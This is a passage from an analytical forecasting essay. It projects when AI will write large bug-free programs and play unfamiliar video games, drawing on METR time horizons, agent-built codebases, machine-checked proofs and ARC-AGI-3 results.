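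A second model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 31 percentage points lower on the first 48 steps when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These were small models answering in a single reply, so the size of the effect may differ for leading agents working on software. Still, its direction is a reason to expect a long program to require more doublings than Ord's model gives.

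### A worked count

The following count starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours on 20 November 2026, the rough figure used earlier for GPT-6 Astra. The target is a 200-hour task, the low conversion for 10,000 lines of code. Each doubling takes 3.6 months. Success means passing an automatic check like the ones METR uses, which is a weaker requirement than having no bugs.

The extra length takes 2.3 doublings, or 8.4 months, which gives the July 2027 date at 50% reliability. Requiring 90% reliability adds 3.7 doublings on METR's curve, for a total of 6.0 doublings and a wait of 21.5 months. Requiring 99% adds 7.7 instead, for a total of 10.0 doublings and a wait of 36 months.

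| Success rate on 200-hour tasks | Constant failure rate | METR's curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | July 2027 | July 2027 | July 2027 |
| 90% | May 2028 | September 2028 | December 2028 |
| 99% | May 2029 | November 2029 | August 2030 |

Even at 90% reliability, the reliability requirement adds more to the wait than task length does. METR's curve and the Weibull curve give 90% dates only three months apart, so a forecaster can use either. Assuming a constant failure rate gives earlier dates but underestimates the measured gap between 50% and 80% reliability, so those dates are best treated as a lower limit. At 99%, the three curves differ by 15 months, and no measurement yet shows which is most accurate.

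The same arithmetic can check other people's forecasts. *AIs doing 4-Hour Well-Defined Software Tasks by 2028* extends METR's trend to predict 95–99% success on such tasks by 2028. On METR's curve, 95% success on four-hour tasks requires a 50% horizon of 120 hours, and 99% requires about 800. These are 1.6 and 4.3 doublings from a 50% horizon of 40 hours, which gives May 2027 and March 2028. The lower end of the forecast looks cautious, but on this arithmetic the upper end is right only if "by 2028" includes the first months of that year.

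All these dates depend on the 40-hour starting level. If the program is more like the research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the time, the 50% horizon is closer to two or three hours. That adds about four doublings and makes every date in the table about 14 months later. The wider gap on those tasks would delay the 90% and 99% dates further.

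## The projection applied to large codebases without bugs

If AI agents start from a 40-hour horizon, they should succeed at half of all 200-hour tasks, each equivalent to roughly 10,000 lines of code, by July 2027. But agents had already written programs of 100,000 and even a million lines by February 2026. Those programs had many bugs, so length and correctness need separate forecasts.

### How long AI-written programs have become

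In January 2026, the company behind the code editor Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that they ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines. Some agents planned the work, others wrote the code, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents* (2026) reports that no person intervened and that the result was buggy and incomplete. One of Cursor's engineers admitted he wouldn't replace Chrome with it yet. In a post republished in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Simon Willison noted a garbled tab name and a huge plus sign near Google's search button. The browser still arrived about three years sooner than he had predicted.

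Anthropic's C compiler, from February 2026, is a tenth as long but much better tested. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it without internet access, using only the standard library of the programming language Rust. The compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed.

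The compiler relies on GCC, the standard open-source compiler, for one component needed to start Linux on x86 processors. That component has to fit in 32 kilobytes, but the agents' version took over 60. The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

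A third project, Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, has a more exact test. In this benchmark, developed with METR, an AI rebuilds an existing program without seeing its code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. The best versions failed only one test, for a rarely used command that edits dates.

| | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's C compiler | gotree |
|---|---|---|---|
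| Published | January 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Lines | over 1,000,000 | 100,000 | about 16,000 in the original |
| Time | close to a week | two weeks | 14 hours |
| Cost | no figure, but trillions of tokens | just under $20,000 | $251 |
| Human help | agent roles and prompts | outline of the design, test system improved during the run | existing program, manual and tests |
| Tests passed | no figure | 99% in most test suites | 2,000 of 2,001 |

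Cursor had even longer programs in progress. A copy of *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* lists an imitation of Excel with 1.6 million lines and a Windows 7 emulator with 1.2 million.

The next table compares the three finished projects with forecasts that start from Zoellner's 250 lines in March 2025.

| Project | Actual lines | Forecast, 7-month doubling | Forecast, 4-month doubling | When the two forecasts reach the actual length |
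|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 1,000,000 | 670 | 1,400 | March 2032, March 2029 |
| C compiler | 100,000 | 740 | 1,700 | April 2030, February 2028 |
| gotree | 16,000 | 1,100 | 3,400 | September 2028, March 2027 |

Both forecasts were far too slow. Starting from the 1,000 lines that qumeric reported getting from an agent quadruples the predicted number of lines at every date, but even the faster forecast then gives only 5,700 lines for January 2026.

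The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Zoellner's figure was what one model could do consistently in one reply, while these projects are showpieces by teams of agents. Carlini's agents worked in nearly 2,000 sessions, so the average session added only about 50 lines to the finished compiler, though this is a rough guide because sessions also went into testing and rewriting. The models didn't have to become 400 times better at writing code in one go, because most of the extra length came from running many sessions and giving them a way to share their work. Developers can add more agents, but each one costs money, so this kind of growth needn't follow the trend in what a single agent can do.

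MirrorCode can also be used to check the conversion from lines to hours. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree. At that speed, 10,000 lines take between 50 and 425 hours. The low conversion used earlier, 200 hours, is within this range, but the high one, 4,000 hours, is far above it. The high conversion may still be right for a program that has no original to copy and must be free of bugs.

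### Tests and reviewers

The rebuilt gotree fails MirrorCode's test because Epoch AI counts a program as solved only if the AI's version produces exactly the right output on every test. The AI can run the original program as often as it likes and read its documentation, but it has no internet access. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the AI never sees about a third of them, so it can't pass by storing the answers. The leaderboard uses 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages, and allows seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt.

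Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported a best score of 56%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* attributes that score to Claude Opus 4.7 and adds that every model failed the most complex programs. Stronger models have come out since, so 56% probably understates what AI can do at the end of 2026. But the models had probably seen the original code during training, and Epoch AI can't rule out that this helped them. Still, the models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed at some they had memorised.

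If success on MirrorCode follows METR's curve with its typical slope of 0.6, going from 56% to reliable success at 90% takes roughly 3.3 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is about a year, so models would reach 90% in the middle of 2027. The slope could easily be different on MirrorCode, and the programs that every model failed may take longer.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass automated tests. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI and 47 written by people, without knowing which were which. The projects had already accepted all 47 human changes, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent judgment, and the estimate of about half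 includes this correction.

Many of these rejected changes worked. Maintainers often objected to poor style or to code that ignored the project's conventions, although in other cases the change broke something else or didn't fix the problem. The AI also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a change after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The rate at which maintainers accepted changes seemed to improve 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. METR considers this weak evidence because the difference was no longer significant when it looked only at the leading models.

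Programmers finish large programs because they revise what reviewers reject, so the acceptance rate should not be treated as a bug rate and compounded over a whole program. The human versions of these changes averaged about 17 lines, so 10,000 lines correspond to about 588 changes. If each change had an independent 50% chance of being good enough, an AI would almost never finish a program of that length. With the human rate of 68%, the same calculation implies that human programmers would almost never finish one either, since 0.68 multiplied by itself 588 times is practically zero.

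Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, is meant to measure what maintainers want. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that correct code is now the minimum and that the real test is whether a maintainer would merge it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an earlier version graded each change with hidden tests and a checklist written by maintainers, which covered correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and project conventions. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. The following month, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best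 in its comparison. FrontierCode is made up of hard problems, while METR's sample was mostly small fixes, so this score doesn't mean that AI has stood still since METR's study.

The newest models still do some things that maintainers dislike. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for agents that duplicate existing code instead of combining the copies. Users would not notice the duplication, but a programmer who later fixes a bug in one copy may miss the other.

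### What machine-checked proofs add

Formal verification rules out only the kinds of bug that the specification describes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest example so far, a project with the verification company Theorem that covers 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz. OSS-Fuzz is a Google project for fuzzing, which means trying to crash software by feeding it huge numbers of varied inputs. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes its input to part of a library. The researchers converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that the compiled programs met them.

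EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) defines the property as a normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (assertions are checks that programmers build into their code). A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, which attackers can often exploit. The guarantee holds for every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

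| The proofs cover | The proofs don't cover |
|---|---|
| crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | wrong answers that cause none of these |
| 239 test programs | parts of the libraries that those programs never use |
| every input under 64 MB | larger inputs |
| programs with a single thread | programs that run several threads at once |
| a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor | differences between that model and a real computer |

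A library that sorted "Zhang" before "Adams" could still satisfy all of these proofs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs, meaning behaviour that breaks the unwritten rules of how a program should work. Automated tools rarely detect them because nothing crashes. The project therefore gives strong evidence about one important class of bugs, mostly in code that people wrote, but much weaker evidence about whether AI can write a large program that does everything it should.

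The effort was still large. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length of the proofs in its headline. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions at about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory. By comparison, Anthropic says experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel.

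Proofs of full correctness are possible when a precise standard exists. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes ten agents that wrote their own version of zlib and proved properties of it. This is closer to Marcus's task because the AI also wrote the program. A C compiler can also be proved correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a C compiler that researchers proved correct with the proof assistant Rocq, among the field's first major successes. Carlini's agents relied only on tests when they wrote their C compiler.

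The model of the computer is also improving. RISC-V is much less common than x86, which most PCs and servers use. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux and believes it is the first published. Because the proof is about the compiled program rather than its source code, it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct.

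*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in a cryptographic system whose developers had announced a project to verify all its core components. The verification established strong security properties for only some parts of the system.

People who do this work increasingly find the specification harder than the proof. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that people had to check by hand every definition and every statement to be proved, and that they spent most of their time making Claude's versions readable. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an Anthropic manager who had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software package into formal language. A couple of short prompts led to 16 fixes. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs, but note that it doesn't show whether the code is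 correct, because that depends on whether the formal model and the specification are right.

### How a checker makes very long work possible

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case of long work with an exact specification. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking a reviewer found a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents translated a simplified version of his proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. In 11 days in August 2026, the agents wrote 13 million lines and proved the 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses.

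Without a checker, even very careful work on this scale would almost certainly contain a mistake. If each theorem had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 29,500 were right would be less than one in six trillion. A 90% chance of no mistakes would require an error rate of one in 280,000. With a checker, the agent learns at once that a step has failed and can try again. If only one attempt in five succeeds, the agents need about 147,500 attempts instead of 29,500, but no mistake carries over into the next theorem. Low reliability therefore increases the work without adding doublings. If an agent always fails at a particular theorem, trying again doesn't help, and the agents have to break it into easier ones.

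Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models, since it doesn't matter if they write nonsense when a small, verified checker rejects it. But checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and anyone can recheck Claude's proof with a corrected version of Lean, which is far easier than reading 13 million lines.

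The proof also shows how little a line count means. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced it in 28.7 hours with one-seventh as many lines, a difference of 2.8 doublings in length for the same theorem. The first proof is correct, but Anthropic acknowledges in a guide to it that Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs, would not accept it in its current form. Maintainers of ordinary software often object to working code for similar reasons.

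### When a long project is many short ones

These projects took far more work than a single agent's time horizon would suggest, which fits an argument Ajeya Cotra made in March 2026. People can't usefully share a one-hour task, such as fixing one failing test, because each action depends on everything before it. They can share an eight-hour task, but the parts keep affecting one another. A month of work divides quite well, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller milestones. Cotra suspects that most large software projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

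If this is completely true, the time horizon stops mattering at some point. Cotra suggests that once agents can consistently do 80-hour tasks, they could keep making progress on a project of any size. Some agents would manage and divide the work, others would do the parts, and written records would replace the memory of a person who knows the whole project.

Cotra doubts that dividing the work this way will fully succeed, because people on a large project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that task lists don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that people without this knowledge could carry it out might take two months of full-time work. That is roughly 350 hours, or 2.1 doublings beyond 80 hours. The horizon would then still matter, but for the planning rather than the whole project. She nevertheless expects the approach to work for a surprisingly large class of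 software, because agents can cheaply keep far more detailed records than people have the patience to keep.

Requiring AI to succeed "consistently" makes the projected date later. A 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 is one doubling short of 80 hours. Succeeding at 80-hour tasks 90% of the time takes another 3.7 doublings on METR's curve. At 3.6 months each, the 4.7 doublings would take until April 2028. Teams of agents finished much larger projects without this reliability because tests or a proof checker caught many of their failures.

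Carlini's compiler shows the strength of the argument and its limits. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. When the agents turned to compiling Linux, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC and only some files with the new compiler, so each agent could look for bugs in different files. He could divide the task this way only because a correct compiler already existed.

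Coordination was difficult elsewhere too. When Cursor gave all its agents equal status, they avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes, and a system for reserving tasks slowed 20 agents to the speed of two or three. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when they use one another as tools, with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle as long-lived colleagues without a clear hierarchy. The first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that records how each theorem depends on smaller ones, described in DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026).

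The November run is better evidence for Cotra's argument, because its 1,000 agents had neither that platform nor a researcher directing them. They organised themselves with a shared database, and the only structure imposed on them was a division into one lead agent and 999 helpers. However, they received 59 intermediate milestones and 47 results that the earlier team had proved, so people and earlier agents had already done part of the planning.

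Mathematics is also unusually easy to divide among agents. A theorem's statement specifies exactly what other agents can rely on, so they never need to read its proof. Two parts of an ordinary program may each work alone but fail together, for example if one stores prices in dollars and the other expects cents. Agents can divide such a program safely only if someone has written down details like this.

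### Where the code task stands

By December 2026, AI met some readings of "bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" and not others.

| Reading | Does AI meet it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| mostly works | yes, at ten times this length | nothing |
| passes every test against an existing program | often, but not for the most complex programs | more doublings |
| has no more bugs than a human's version | plausible for well-specified programs | a fair comparison at this length |
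| satisfies a project's maintainers | sometimes | better judgment and clearer conventions |
| provably never crashes | yes, for 239 test programs under the stated conditions | proofs for whole applications |
| provably does everything it should | for some programs with an exact standard, such as zlib | a complete specification |
| has no bugs, starting from a non-expert's description | no | a specification and more reliable agents |

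Length is no longer an obstacle under any of these readings. Money isn't either, since the compiler cost 2% of the $1 million that Marcus and Brundage allow for each task. They also allow ten person-weeks of human work, which would be enough to write a large set of tests, but it is unclear whether the judges would accept so much expert help in a task meant for a non-expert user.

A precise specification can lengthen an agent's time horizon by several doublings. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra thought agents in early 2026 already had a horizon of over 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, such as the compiler. The difference is at least three doublings, or 11 months at the recent pace. Her 100-hour figure is an impression from a few prominent successes, so it may be too high. The rebuilding of gotree supports it, though, since a person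 would need at least 80 hours for that task.

For the strict reading, a better specification is therefore the more important of the two missing pieces. More doublings would help an agent meet a specification, but they wouldn't determine whether "de Vries" belongs before or after "Zhang". An agent could ask the user, as Marcus's wording allows, and newer models should get better at noticing what they need to ask. But noticing this takes judgment, which METR's trend measures poorly, so a forecaster can't assume that this ability doubles every 3.6 months.

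The earlier calculation gave September 2028 for 90% success on 200-hour tasks. That date is probably too late for programs with an exact specification and a good automatic checker, because agents already rebuild many programs that would take people weeks. The date could easily be too early for a program that a non-expert describes in conversation. In that case, the forecaster first has to decide how to determine whether the program has no bugs.

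## The projection applied to video games the AI has never seen

The game task in the Marcus–Brundage bet suits the method less well than the code task because there is no agreed measure of skill at games in general. Points are unsuitable because a thousand may be excellent in one game and trivial in another, and doubling a score rarely means playing twice as well. Skill at a practised game is also a poor guide to skill at a new one. DQN, DeepMind's Atari system from 2015, trained separately on each game, so what it learned from Breakout did not help it play Pong.

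### Practice time on Atari games

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) avoided the problem with points by fixing the score and measuring how much practice algorithms needed to reach it. Dorner used training curves from published papers and counted practice in frames, the individual images a game shows. An algorithm that needs half as many frames to reach the same score is twice as efficient.

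| Task | Time for the necessary practice to halve |
|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, to match DQN's median score | 11 months |
| The same games, to match three later systems | 10, 15 and 18 months |
| Controlling simulated bodies, given their exact positions | 5 to 24 months |
| Controlling simulated bodies, given only images | 4 to 9 months |

DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, which *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) converts to 38.5 days of non-stop play. Dorner's paper gives almost the same number but in hours, evidently by mistake. If the practice needed to match DQN's score had halved every 11 months since February 2015, it would be about seven minutes per game by December 2026. That would satisfy the bet's "minutes or hours", but only for games as simple as these Atari games and at DQN's level of play.

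Dorner warned against such extrapolations. On one task, in which a simulated figure learns to walk, the practice needed halved every five months. If that trend continued, a single frame would be enough within six and a half years, but one image is too little to learn walking from. Progress was also uneven, with hardly any on Atari in 2016, and the record on all 57 games dated from 2018. Some of the gains didn't need a new idea. Researchers changed the settings of an existing algorithm and made it more than ten times as efficient when practice was scarce, which is 3.3 doublings.

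The trend continued for a while. In 2021 a system called EfficientZero reportedly came close to DQN's results on 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each, 500 times less practice than DQN had. That is nine doublings in 80 months, or one every nine months. But this measure has since become less relevant to unfamiliar games, because language models may need no practice at all.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a first attempt

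The best-known test of such first attempts is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small games made by human designers. Anyone can play 25 of them, and the foundation reserves 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its annual competition.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The designers used no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, such as green for "go", and avoided similarities to existing games. They also compared the games with one another. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions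 combined, the games were probably too similar.

ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try the games, with ten people attempting each one. It accepted a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The 100% human score that ARC Prize reports therefore means only that, for each game, some people could complete it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

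The score measures action efficiency, which is how many moves the AI needs to complete a level compared with people. If the human baseline is *h* moves and the AI needs *a* moves, it scores (*h* ÷ *a*)² for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating people. An AI that takes 20 moves where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops the AI after five times the human number of moves, so an AI that needs more than that scores zero on the level.

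Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so the easy first level is worth 4.8% of the game's score and the last is worth 29%. The overall score is the average across all games.

### Results from March to December 2026

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that leading AI systems scored 0.26% at launch. Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100%. The table combines the dated scores in ARC Prize's *Results* with those for the foundation's standard scaffold, all for hidden games.

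| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard scaffold | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | best at launch | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | no figure | 99.09% |
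| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of two early models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (which scored 0.18%). Their most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus saw that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target pattern.

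Models also mistook new games for ones they knew from their training data. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as the ball-and-bricks game Breakout and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. In other cases a model won a level without understanding why. Opus completed the first level of one game in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets.

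In late July, OpenAI found that the scaffold caused part of the problem. The scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise long histories, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted such settings as long as they were available to every customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3.

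ARC Prize now tests models both with a standard scaffold and with the developer's own memory features. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. With OpenAI's memory features, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", and up to 99.9% with more reasoning. It used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra kept track of each game in a compact notation of its own, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

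The higher scores are the relevant ones for the bet, because Marcus and Brundage allow ten person-weeks on each task and a commercial product's memory features aren't specific to any game. The lower scores are better for comparing models from different companies. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard scaffold, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but that GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher when each uses its own company's features.

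### The date the method would have given

Suppose a forecaster had applied the method on 1 May 2026, when ARC Prize published its analysis of GPT-5.5. The score had grown from 0.26% to 0.43% in 37 days, a factor of 1.65 or 0.73 doublings, which is a rate of one doubling every 51 days. Going from 0.43% to 100% requires growth by a factor of 233, or 7.9 doublings. At that rate, the score would reach 100% in 401 days, in June 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached it in 124 days, nine months earlier than forecast.

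The next table repeats the calculation with other inputs a forecaster might have chosen in 2026.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Forecast date for 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26% in March, 0.43% in May | 51 days | June 2027 |
| 0.50% in March, 0.43% in May | none, because the score fell | never |
| 0.43% in May, with METR's recent rate | 3.6 months | September 2028 |
| 0.43% in May, 7.78% on 9 July | 17 days | 8 September 2026 |
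| 7.78% on 9 July, 30.16% on 24 July | 8 days | 6 August 2026 |

The second row uses Claude Opus 4.6's launch score from the April version of the *ARC-AGI-3* report. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.51%. The trend disappears with either figure. The fourth row is off by only six days, but this is mostly luck, because it compares scores from the standard scaffold with a result that depended on OpenAI's memory features. No model had reached 100% on the standard scaffold by early December.

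The first two scores were too small to support any trend. If all 55 hidden games had six levels, completing one first level as efficiently as people would add 0.087 percentage points to the total. A score of 0.26% would be equivalent to completing three first levels this way, and 0.43% to completing five. The forecast for June 2027 therefore depends on a difference of about two levels, which the designers had deliberately made easy. It would be unreliable even if percentages could keep doubling indefinitely.

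### What a score near zero can support

ARC Prize had expected AI to go through a stage of completing games inefficiently, but the leading models mostly skipped it. ARC Prize describes the pattern as "binary-like" because once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. If the models had gone through that stage, a forecaster could have measured the ratio of AI moves to human moves and counted how many times it halved.

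Steady improvement can produce such a jump. Suppose completing a game requires 12 correct conclusions about its rules, and one mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each conclusion right 60% of the time completes 0.2% of games. At 80% it completes 7%, at 90% it completes 28%, and at 99% it completes 89%. Going from 60% to 80% multiplies the number of completed games by 32, or five doublings, but most of the final score comes from the later improvements. Real models can correct mistakes, so these numbers only illustrate how scores on a test that requires many things to go right can stay near zero while the underlying ability grows.

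A score near zero is good evidence that a model can't yet do the task in that set-up, but poor evidence of how long that will remain true. Because ARC Prize stops slow attempts, a model that needed six times as many moves as people on every level would score zero, the same as a model that understood nothing. A forecaster could have distinguished the two models only by watching the recordings.

Experiments with other scaffolds gave better early warning. Before the launch, a Duke University team let Claude Opus 4.6 write code to search its history of moves. The model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at zero on another game. The model could already reason well enough to win some games, but poor access to what it had seen was holding it back.

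Later scaffolds worked on far more of the public games. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against earlier play, and use it to plan. They reported a score of about 99% using Claude Opus 4.8, after rerunning games with low scores on Claude Fable 5 and keeping the better result. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% for an agent system built around Claude Opus 5. The foundation doesn't count public results because those games are easier and developers can study them. Still, a forecaster who saw models reach 99% with better scaffolds had good reason to expect hidden-game scores to rise quickly once models could use their memory well.

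Progress was also less gradual than the record scores suggest, because many capable models remained near zero. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 have almost the same score on ARC-AGI-2, an older benchmark of static puzzles (81.7% and 83.9%). On ARC-AGI-3, *Results* lists 2.55% for Inkling and 72.44% for Sonnet. Skill at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle therefore doesn't guarantee skill at another, although the two models may have used different scaffolds.

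### From small grids to commercial games

ARC-AGI-3 covers part of the bet's game task well. Its hidden games are new and have no published solutions, and later levels combine rules learned earlier, so the games require original puzzle-solving. But ARC Prize points out that they have a narrow format and predictable rules. Most commercial games are longer, have far more detailed graphics and involve chance, and many run in real time.

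Length seems to be the smallest of these obstacles. Successful human attempts at ARC-AGI-3 games took about eight minutes, so a 50-hour game is 375 times as long, or 8.6 doublings. At METR's recent pace, those doublings would take two and a half years. Yet Claude Fable had already finished Pokémon FireRed by August 2026, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished it too, using only images of the screen. A long game usually consists of many short problems, much like the large codebases that agents write in separate sessions. But FireRed is an old game with many guides, so finishing it is evidence that AI can handle long games, not that it can handle unfamiliar ones.

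The best commercial example of a novel game is Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the end of GPT-5.6 Sol's training data. The player fights a series of battles and builds a deck of cards along the way. OpenAI describes a recording by the researcher Ethan Mollick in which the model wins one of the game's randomised daily challenges. One win is weaker evidence than a success rate, and guides to the first Slay the Spire would have helped the model. But the bet requires only that the model learn the basics, which a player who wins a daily challenge has done, and not that it match the top player's win rate, as Cotra had asked.

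A programmer who blogs as vjeux has offered $10,000 for passing a cleaner test. The AI must win Gambonanza, a turn-based game inspired by chess, without any prior knowledge of it. It can see only the pixels on the screen and act only through the mouse. It may write code and search the web, but not for anything about the game itself, and nobody may help it once it starts. If guides to the game get into training data, vjeux may switch to a similar game. He beat Gambonanza in about two hours on his first try, and thinks a good player can win every time.

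These rules exclude most of the shortcuts that make other results hard to interpret, but the target is still easier than the bet's. Gambonanza has no time limit, its buttons stay in fixed positions, and its similarity to chess helps a model that knows chess. The prize also requires only one victory. A system with a 10% chance of winning each independent attempt would have a 90% chance of winning at least once in 22 attempts. Winning the prize would be strong evidence that AI can learn an unfamiliar game from its screen, but weak evidence that it can do so reliably or with "almost any" game.

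Real-time play is a bigger step. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves and ignores thinking time, while in an action game a player who thinks for five seconds may already have lost. Suppose a game needs two decisions a second and a model takes five seconds for each. The model is ten times too slow, so its decision time would have to halve about 3.3 times. Pausing the game for every decision would solve the problem, but three hours of play would then take 30 hours, and judges might not accept that as playing the same game.

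A model can also write a fast program to play for it. In a scaffold that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote one program to find a route through a maze game with guards, another for combat and a third to predict where the patrols would move. Programs like these react in a fraction of a second, so the model only needs to think when the game does something the programs don't predict. But the maze game was turn-based and used a small grid. In a modern action game, the program would first have to recognise the guards in detailed, moving images, which is much harder than reading coloured cells.

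### Are there enough games to train on?

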